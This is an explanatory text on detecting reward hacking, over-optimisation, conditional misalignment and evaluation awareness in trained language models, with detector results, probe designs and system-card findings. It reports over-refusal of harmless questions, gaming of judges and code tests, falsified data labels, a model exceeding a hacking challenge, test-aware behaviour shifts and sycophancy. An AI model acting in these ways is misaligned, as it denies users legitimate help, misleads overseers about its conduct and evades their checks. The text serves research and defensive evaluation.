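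Optimisation can magnify even a weak cue in the data. In the summarisation data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and a classifier based on length would have done little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning then doubled the length of the policy's summaries. So a data check can find a strong cue that the model is likely to learn, but it can't show how much optimisation will magnify a weak one.

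### Scoring with an outside reward model

Once a policy has started training, a developer can score its answers with a reward model that was not used in that training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* with versions of Llama-2-7B that follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They trained the policies with one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, then replaced both and scored the same answers again.

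When the instructions gave most of the weight to harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model rewarded these refusals and the outside one penalised them. The training score was high because of the refusals. This happened with every training method the team compared, since all the methods used the same reward model.

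The problem appeared on prompts from HH-RLHF but not on those from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. BeaverTails prompts are harmful, so refusing them is the right response, and a policy that refuses everything looks safe. An outside reward model can therefore expose excessive refusal only if the test also includes harmless questions.

The same exercise revealed a different fault in Rewards-in-Context, a method that fine-tunes a model to produce answers with specified reward values. It trained well under the original reward models, but its results were much worse under the outside ones on both datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the original reward models instead of the qualities they were meant to measure. The best-performing method stayed ahead, so changing the reward model doesn't make every result look worse.

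Rescoring takes little compute because it needs no further training. But when two reward models disagree, someone has to read the answers to find out which is wrong. The outside model should also be trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a separate language model not trained on those data. They found more over-optimisation with the separate model.

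Even an independent judge can share the bias. When Wang and colleagues added a reward for self-praise in the instruction-following task, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without that reward. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as an outside check would have chosen the worse policy.

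Human judgements of the policy's current answers avoid some of these problems. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used two policies to generate answers to 1,000 prompts, then compared people's choices with those of their best reward model. The choices differed on 35% to 40% of pairs, although the reward model did well on standard tests. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement, since people often differ from each other too. But when the team removed the prompts that caused the mismatches and ran RLHF again, the results improved significantly, which is another case of a smaller set of prompts working better than the full one.

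Lu and colleagues also propose an automatic estimate, for use when human judgements are too expensive. For each prompt $x$, they collect responses $r_i$ that are known to be worse than a good reference answer, for instance by asking GPT-4 to write them, and calculate

$$\sum_i P(r_i \mid x)\,\epsilon(r_i)$$

where $P$ is the policy's probability of writing the response and $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the reward model scores it above the reference answer, or zero if it doesn't. The sum is large when the policy is likely to write something that the reward model overrates. It can only include errors that the collected responses trigger.

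*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces this fixed collection with a search for responses that exploit a reward model. One model searches for these responses, while another learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations and reduces the reward for suspicious responses during training. This should find more errors than a list written in advance, but it may still miss some exploits.

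For code, the outside check can be a set of hidden tests, which a program that cheats should fail even though it passes the visible ones. This usually worked in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of such cheating, but in three cases Claude Code used a rule of thumb that passed both sets without solving the general problem. The problem's test cases were badly distributed, so holding some of them back as hidden tests didn't cover what the visible tests missed.

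### When several reward models agree

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then look for responses that the models score very differently. These disagreements can show where the feedback is not enough to determine which answer is better. The ensemble's average or median score can also serve as the training reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this at Google in 2023. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar comparisons of summaries and helpful answers, the standard deviation of the reward models' accuracy was less than one percentage point. As reinforcement learning changed the policy's answers, the reward models' rankings of those answers diverged, and they diverged more when the KL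 penalty was weak.

Using five reward models together helped. In one summarisation test, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble built from the same pretrained model, and to 90% when each member was built from a different one. The members' errors varied more in the second ensemble because they were pretrained separately, even though they learned from the same preference data.

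But the ensemble didn't stop lists from becoming more common or summaries from getting longer, because all its members gave these outputs higher scores. When the team rewarded factual accuracy in summaries, every member gave higher scores to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which have less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, whose earlier study used synthetic labels and found that ensembles worked well against over-optimisation.

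A little arithmetic shows why agreement can mislead. Suppose each reward model's error on a response is the sum of an error $c$ that all members share and an independent error $e_i$ of its own. With $n$ members, the variance of the average's error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{n}$$

If the shared error and $e_i$ each have a variance of 1, a single model's error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. The differences between the models' scores depend only on $e_i$, because the shared error cancels in the subtraction. A policy can therefore exploit a large shared error while the ensemble shows no disagreement.

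Two theoretical papers make this more precise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that an ensemble's members can share. Some raise or lower the score of every answer to a prompt equally, which doesn't affect the choice between answers. Others favour particular answers, and averaging doesn't remove them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average, so adding members only makes the wrong result more consistent.

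Narrow feedback makes the members of a reward model ensemble more likely to share errors. If the longer answer won every comparison, a preference for length would fit the data perfectly, and changing the random seed wouldn't add a counterexample. Members might also disagree about unfamiliar answers, because the data don't settle how to score them, and that disagreement can guide what feedback to collect next. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the existing feedback is enough. Training members on feedback from different raters or topics would probably reveal more than changing seeds, but each member would have less data.

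Ensembles often increase the computing resources needed to train or run the reward models, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes in its review of earlier methods. Some designs reduce this burden by giving one shared network several output layers, or by training small add-ons to it. The members then have even more in common, which may reduce the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

### Signals during the run

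One warning sign during policy training is a DPO loss that collapses early, as it did on the GPT-4o pairs. Developers already record the loss, so this check takes no extra work. A fast drop can also mean that the task is easy, so it makes sense to go back to the classifier test and find out what the model could be using to lower the loss.

A loss that levels off later in training is less informative. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for stopping training in a simulated computing cluster. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the score on a held-out evaluation peaked a little over halfway through and then fell. In the rest, it kept improving. Stopping when the loss had nearly levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs whose score fell and gave false alarms on 24.7% of the others. Stopping after the held-out score had fallen twice in a row caught 99.3% and gave false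 alarms on 1.5%.

Those last figures are too good to expect in practice. The simulation defined a bad run as one whose held-out score falls, and the rule uses that same score. The experiment therefore tests whether the rule works despite noise, not whether a real evaluation score would fall when a model becomes misaligned. About half of the simulated runs were bad, which also kept false alarms to a small share of all alarms. If only 5% were bad, the same error rates would make more than one in five alarms false.

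The simulated runs had an evaluation after every 15% of training, and a rule that required four falls in a row almost never triggered. With evaluations half as frequent, even the two-fall rule usually triggered too late to save much computing time. More frequent evaluations take more computing time but leave less of the damage undetected.

Real training runs show the expected gap. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. Beigi and colleagues also asked the model at intervals whether given solutions were correct and whether the tests would accept them. The model got better at telling the two apart before it began to cheat often, and its answers helped predict later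 cheating. Asking these questions could give an earlier warning than the scores, though a model that understands a weakness in its tests won't necessarily exploit it.

Developers often have no complete tests or gold reward to compare with the proxy. Wang and colleagues therefore used several detectors to identify when the policy had started to exploit the judge, giving them only the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and proxy scores from their six runs. They built RHDA, an AI agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and tests it by running code. They also tried the general coding agent Claude Code and a fixed monitor that read the policy's reasoning at 16 points in each run.

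| Detector | Runs missed, out of 6 | Average error when it raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 steps |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 45 steps |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 70 steps |
| Fixed monitor, no scores | 3 | 72 steps |
| Fixed monitor, with proxy scores | 3 | 100 steps |

Seeing the proxy score didn't help the fixed monitor, which fits the view that the score alone carries little information. Comparing answers over time worked better, because a closing line of self-praise looks suspicious only once it has spread to most answers. The policy exploited the judge in all six runs, so these results measure missed and mistimed alarms but not false alarms on runs without exploitation. Some alarms were far too early. With Haiku, Claude Code put the start of one episode about 300 steps before the shortcut had taken hold.

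A statistical alternative looks for answers that are unlike those of the starting model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to keep only the information it needs to predict preferences. They recorded its internal representation $s$ of each answer and measured the distance from the starting model's answers:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

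Here $\mu$ is the average representation of the starting model's answers and $\Sigma$ describes how those representations vary. The method flags an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance, so about 1% of answers like the starting model's will be flagged by mistake if the statistical assumptions hold. A growing share of flagged answers suggests over-optimisation.

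Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. But the check needs this special type of reward model, because Miao and colleagues didn't see the pattern in standard ones. An unusually good answer could also be an outlier, and a model that starts with a bad habit could keep it without being flagged.

Detectors for cheating on code have the highest reported accuracy. Those in *HACKTRACE* (2026) scored between 0.974 and 0.998 on AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random example of cheating above a random honest one. These figures come from the project's own test set, and the rate of false alarms in use would depend on where a developer set the threshold. Evaluating one detector setup cost less than $5 in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of reward hacking. Keeping detectors accurate is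 harder. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15,247 training episodes in games and other non-language tasks, and warns that changing conditions, false alarms and policies that adapt to the detector make the methods less effective in practice.

All of these detectors check for a policy that gains reward without doing the task well. They would have flagged nothing in CoinRun, because the agent did collect the coin in every successful training run. To detect goal misgeneralisation during training, the held-out evaluation must include its own cases in which pursuing the intended goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing the unintended one.

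The last signal is the KL divergence. The selection model described earlier gives a limit on how much divergence a set of comparisons can support, but that limit depends on a quantity nobody can yet measure. Developers can instead find a limit by training with several strengths of KL penalty and noting where an independent evaluation stops improving. When Eisenstein and colleagues varied the penalty, the scores from their larger reward model sometimes fell at high divergence while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, so the limit depends on the reward model as well as the amount of data.

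Repeating that experiment on the two feedback sets from the crossed comparison would test the warning directly. If performance on the third test peaked at a lower KL divergence with the narrow set, and the proxy reward kept rising afterwards, a high score on narrow feedback would more often come from a run that had continued past its peak performance. The experiment would take several full training runs for each set, so it suits a small model better than a final one.

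## Testing the trained model before release

After training, a developer can test how the model behaves in new situations. These tests measure out-of-distribution alignment more directly than any check on the data or the reward model, but only if they include the situations in which the model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in one kind of context can pass many tests set in others.

### Faults that need a cue

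Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. One mixture consisted of recipes, of which 10% to 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient deliberately included and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The team then asked the models eight open-ended questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, each in a plain version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

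Neither model gave misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

The second mixture combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming.

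| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who saw only GPT-4o's standard results would have thought the model safe at either share of insecure code. Replacing most of that code with good conversations made little difference to the model's behaviour in the code-like format.

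Because the harmless examples came from ordinary chat, they penalise a model that misbehaves everywhere much more than one that misbehaves only when a prompt looks like a coding task. In the recipe mixture, the harmless examples were recipes too, so only fish distinguished them from the other examples, and fish became the cue for misbehaving. Adding varied, harmless data can therefore hide a fault without removing it.

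Further training on good data worked better. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. In the code-like format, they fell to 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, which was still ten times the rate on the standard test. The team found these answers because it knew which format to try.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they don't directly test the effect of narrow preference data. Dubiński and colleagues also describe an earlier Anthropic experiment that comes closer. Models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning then went through RLHF on chat-like prompts. Their misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. As the warning predicts, feedback in one format worked much less well outside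 that format.

### Building probes from the training data

Dubiński and colleagues' matched questions suggest a procedure that other developers could use:

1. Divide the training data by source and purpose, and list what makes the prompts in each part recognisable, such as their topic, layout, wording, system prompt or tools.
2. Choose questions where misbehaviour would matter, and write each one with and without one of those features, keeping everything else the same.
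3. Put both versions to the trained model and to the model from which training started.
4. Sample many answers to each version and compare the results question by question.

The starting model is needed because some cues are provocative in themselves. If $m$ is the rate of misaligned answers, the effect of training on the response to a cue is

$$\big(m_{\text{cue}} - m_{\text{plain}}\big)_{\text{trained}} - \big(m_{\text{cue}} - m_{\text{plain}}\big)_{\text{start}}$$

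Dubiński and colleagues also used models trained on secure code as a control, which helps show whether misbehavior comes from the insecure examples or from training on any code. Comparing individual questions matters because an average can hide differences between them. On one question, GPT-4o misbehaved more often when trained on a moderate share of insecure code than on a large one, although its average rate of misbehavior rose steadily with the share.

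If a model's safety training consists mostly of chats, an obvious pair of tests is the same ethical dilemma with and without tools. If the model was trained on preference data from a single group of raters, the pair might be the same request written in the raters' usual style and in a different style.

The procedure requires many more answers when nobody knows which data are bad. A training set with 50 parts and five recognisable features in each gives 250 cues. At 800 answers per cue, testing them all would take 200,000 answers, which an AI judge can grade. Testing every pair of cues would take about 25 million.

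Some cues are also hard to guess. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler in a particular format, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that prompt and rarely or never did without it. But some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that means the opposite but uses many of the same words. Probes should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data only in wording.

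The source of the training answers also mattered. The team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt saying that this was its job. When the prompt appeared again in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. *More is Less* found a similar safety advantage for a model's own answers. But Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from training on its own answers, so this isn't a dependable remedy.

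### Searching for failures nobody has predicted

Testers can write matched probes only for a cue they already suspect. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool for finding cues automatically. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a chunk share some incidental feature, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears.

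SURF only needs to send prompts to a model and read the answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. A search works as follows:

1. The researcher describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list, for example that the prompt is in Russian or mentions cars, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round usually produces 360 prompts.
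3. The tested model answers, and an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and uses them to decide which attributes to draw more often in the next round.

The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores $s_j$ of the kept prompts whose attributes $A_j$ include it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

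If an attribute appears in three kept prompts that scored 90, 80 and 75, its weight is their sum, 245. The next round draws it 2.7 times as often as an attribute that appears only in one prompt that scored 90. Searches usually settle after 5 to 15 rounds, and the team runs about 15 searches at once because different searches settle on different attributes.

The team searched for five behaviours in situations that didn't call for them. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table gives the share of those prompts that produced a failure.

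| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
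| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |

The search is designed to concentrate on prompts that cause trouble, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means that failures were easy to find, and 0% means that this search found none. When the team reworded the top prompts from nine searches in 20 ways each and sampled 100 answers to every version, the models typically still failed in tens of per cent of cases, which suggests the failures were not flukes.

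Some of the cues are very slight. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. In a follow-up that tried each wording 20 times, it answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A mathematics benchmark could easily miss this fault, since the model can add the numbers correctly.

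### Tracing a failure back to the data

SURF finds a failure but doesn't explain it. To explain failures, Murray and colleagues built TURF, which needs access to the training data. They used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data.

Before tracing a bad answer, TURF uses a language model to list ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response, then groups similar prompt features into 25,000 clusters. One AI judge describes the bad answer's features without knowing what is supposed to be wrong with it, and another picks the three most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data and counts how often the accompanying prompts fall into each cluster. Among the features of the prompt that led to the bad answer, the suspected trigger is the one whose cluster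 has the highest count.

In one case, Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate, formal language. TURF's count for this kind of language was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

A high count shows only a correlation, so the team also retrained models to test for a cause. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples contain questions about when someone invented a thing they did not invent, and the correct response is to point out the error. The model had learned to deny real inventions too, including Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The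 added questions are distinguishing cases, because a model that denies every invention gets them wrong.

Tülu 3's fine-tuning dataset was broad overall, with about 940,000 prompts from many sources, but the model learned shortcuts from narrow parts of it. A single measure of the dataset's breadth would not reveal those parts. Later training with DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the shortcuts and weakened others, in ways the team could not predict.

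SURF has mostly found irritating behaviour so far, and it covers only single replies. A developer could give it descriptions of more serious failures, such as hiding a mistake from a supervisor, but many of those would need longer tests with tools. The original searches also used no system prompt. When the team added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, failures became much less common but still occurred. Developers should therefore test a model with and without the system prompt it will have after release.

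### How much a clean result can show

Suppose a model gives no misaligned answers in $n$ independent samples. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eight questions with 100 answers each give 800 samples. If none of them is a failure, the upper bound on the average failure rate across those eight questions is about 0.37%. For any one question, with only 100 answers, the bound is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

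Tests of this size can miss failures that larger ones find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research ran the model 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. This was a large improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified them in 36 of 100 runs. But at Astra's rate, a test of 800 runs would have a 26% chance of finding no falsified labels.

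The bound applies only to the prompts in the test, so sampling more answers to the same eight questions doesn't show how often the model fails on other questions. If a developer draws 800 prompts at random from real use and samples one answer to each, the same calculation bounds the average failure rate across that kind of use. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 0.75%.

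Random sampling is inefficient when a fault depends on a rare cue. If a model misbehaved only on prompts in a code-like format, in 22.3% of its answers to them, and one user prompt in 1,000 had this format, a developer would need about 13,400 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Twelve prompts in that format would be enough. Probes built from the training data are therefore better for finding out whether a failure exists, although random samples are better for estimating how often users will meet it.

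### When the model recognises a test

A model may recognize any test as a test, even if the designers didn't intend it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass, and more samples of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Models now often recognise that they may be being tested. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because the model mentioned evaluation so often and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI suggests that developers can treat tests in which a model reasons about grading or monitoring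 much like tests it has already seen in training.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that the model didn't always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's researchers read the model's internal activations and found clear signs of awareness without any mention of it in 6.5% of turns. The model mentioned a test in only 1.1%. A developer who discarded only the transcripts that mention a test would keep most of the affected ones.

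Evaluation awareness matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. In Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, 43% of audit transcripts had a score indicating that awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real.

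Matched prompts can measure this effect too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment using a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line to tell the models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a set of honeypots, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The comparison with and without the added line covers a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, much of the improvement on honeypots came from the model recognising that it was being tested.

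### Replaying real conversations

Taking tests from real use can make them less recognisable. OpenAI does this by keeping the beginning of a past conversation, with identifying details removed, and having the new model write the next response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on deliberately challenging prompts.

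To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness might have contributed to it.

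Replayed conversations represent past use well but contain few new situations. People give a more capable model harder tasks and more access, and the dilemmas that matter most for safety may never have come up. Developers still need to invent tests for these cases.

### Tests that turn into training data

An invented test is most informative the first time it is used. If developers train a model on the test or close copies of it, the result becomes a training score, as happened with Anthropic's honeypots. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how some developers disclose that they accidentally trained on test data, which can inflate a model's scores.

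A test can also lose value when developers use it only to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidate models all misbehave 1% of the time, and the developer tests each on 300 samples. Each model has a 5% chance of a clean result, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets one. If the developer releases that model, its clean record is no evidence that it is safer than the others. Testing the chosen model again with new questions would correct the mistake.

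OpenAI created several tests for GPT-6 Astra after its training finished, or without building matching training environments. The table shows how often each model broke the rules at the highest reasoning setting.

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor has just refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets an access barrier or warning | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an easier, forbidden target nearby | 55.4% | 0% |

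These results are better evidence of generalisation than a score on familiar cases, though evaluation awareness could still affect them. But each zero result applies only to a narrow range of situations, as another new test shows. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the challenge, for example by trying to insert malicious code into outside software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

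### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that had good test results. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

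OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

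Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, and the results were generally positive. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

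The trial with users was not fully independent of the training reward, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to that reward. If users rate flattery highly in training, they will probably do so in a trial as well.

It is less clear whether the feedback was narrower. It became broader in one sense, because OpenAI had added feedback from ChatGPT's users, a far larger and more varied group than any team of paid raters. But it may have rewarded a narrower set of qualities, since a thumbs-up mostly records whether an answer pleased someone at the time.

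An example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but two points lower on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ points. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ points. The two cases differ only in how the feedback is weighted.

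The case therefore gives more support to the view that breadth is the wrong thing to count than to the warning about narrow feedback. It is weak evidence about the training score, because OpenAI's two accounts include neither the weights nor the rewards that the old and new versions earned. A fairly simple test might have caught the problem by describing the same bad plan twice, once neutrally and once as the user's own cherished idea, and comparing the answers. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.
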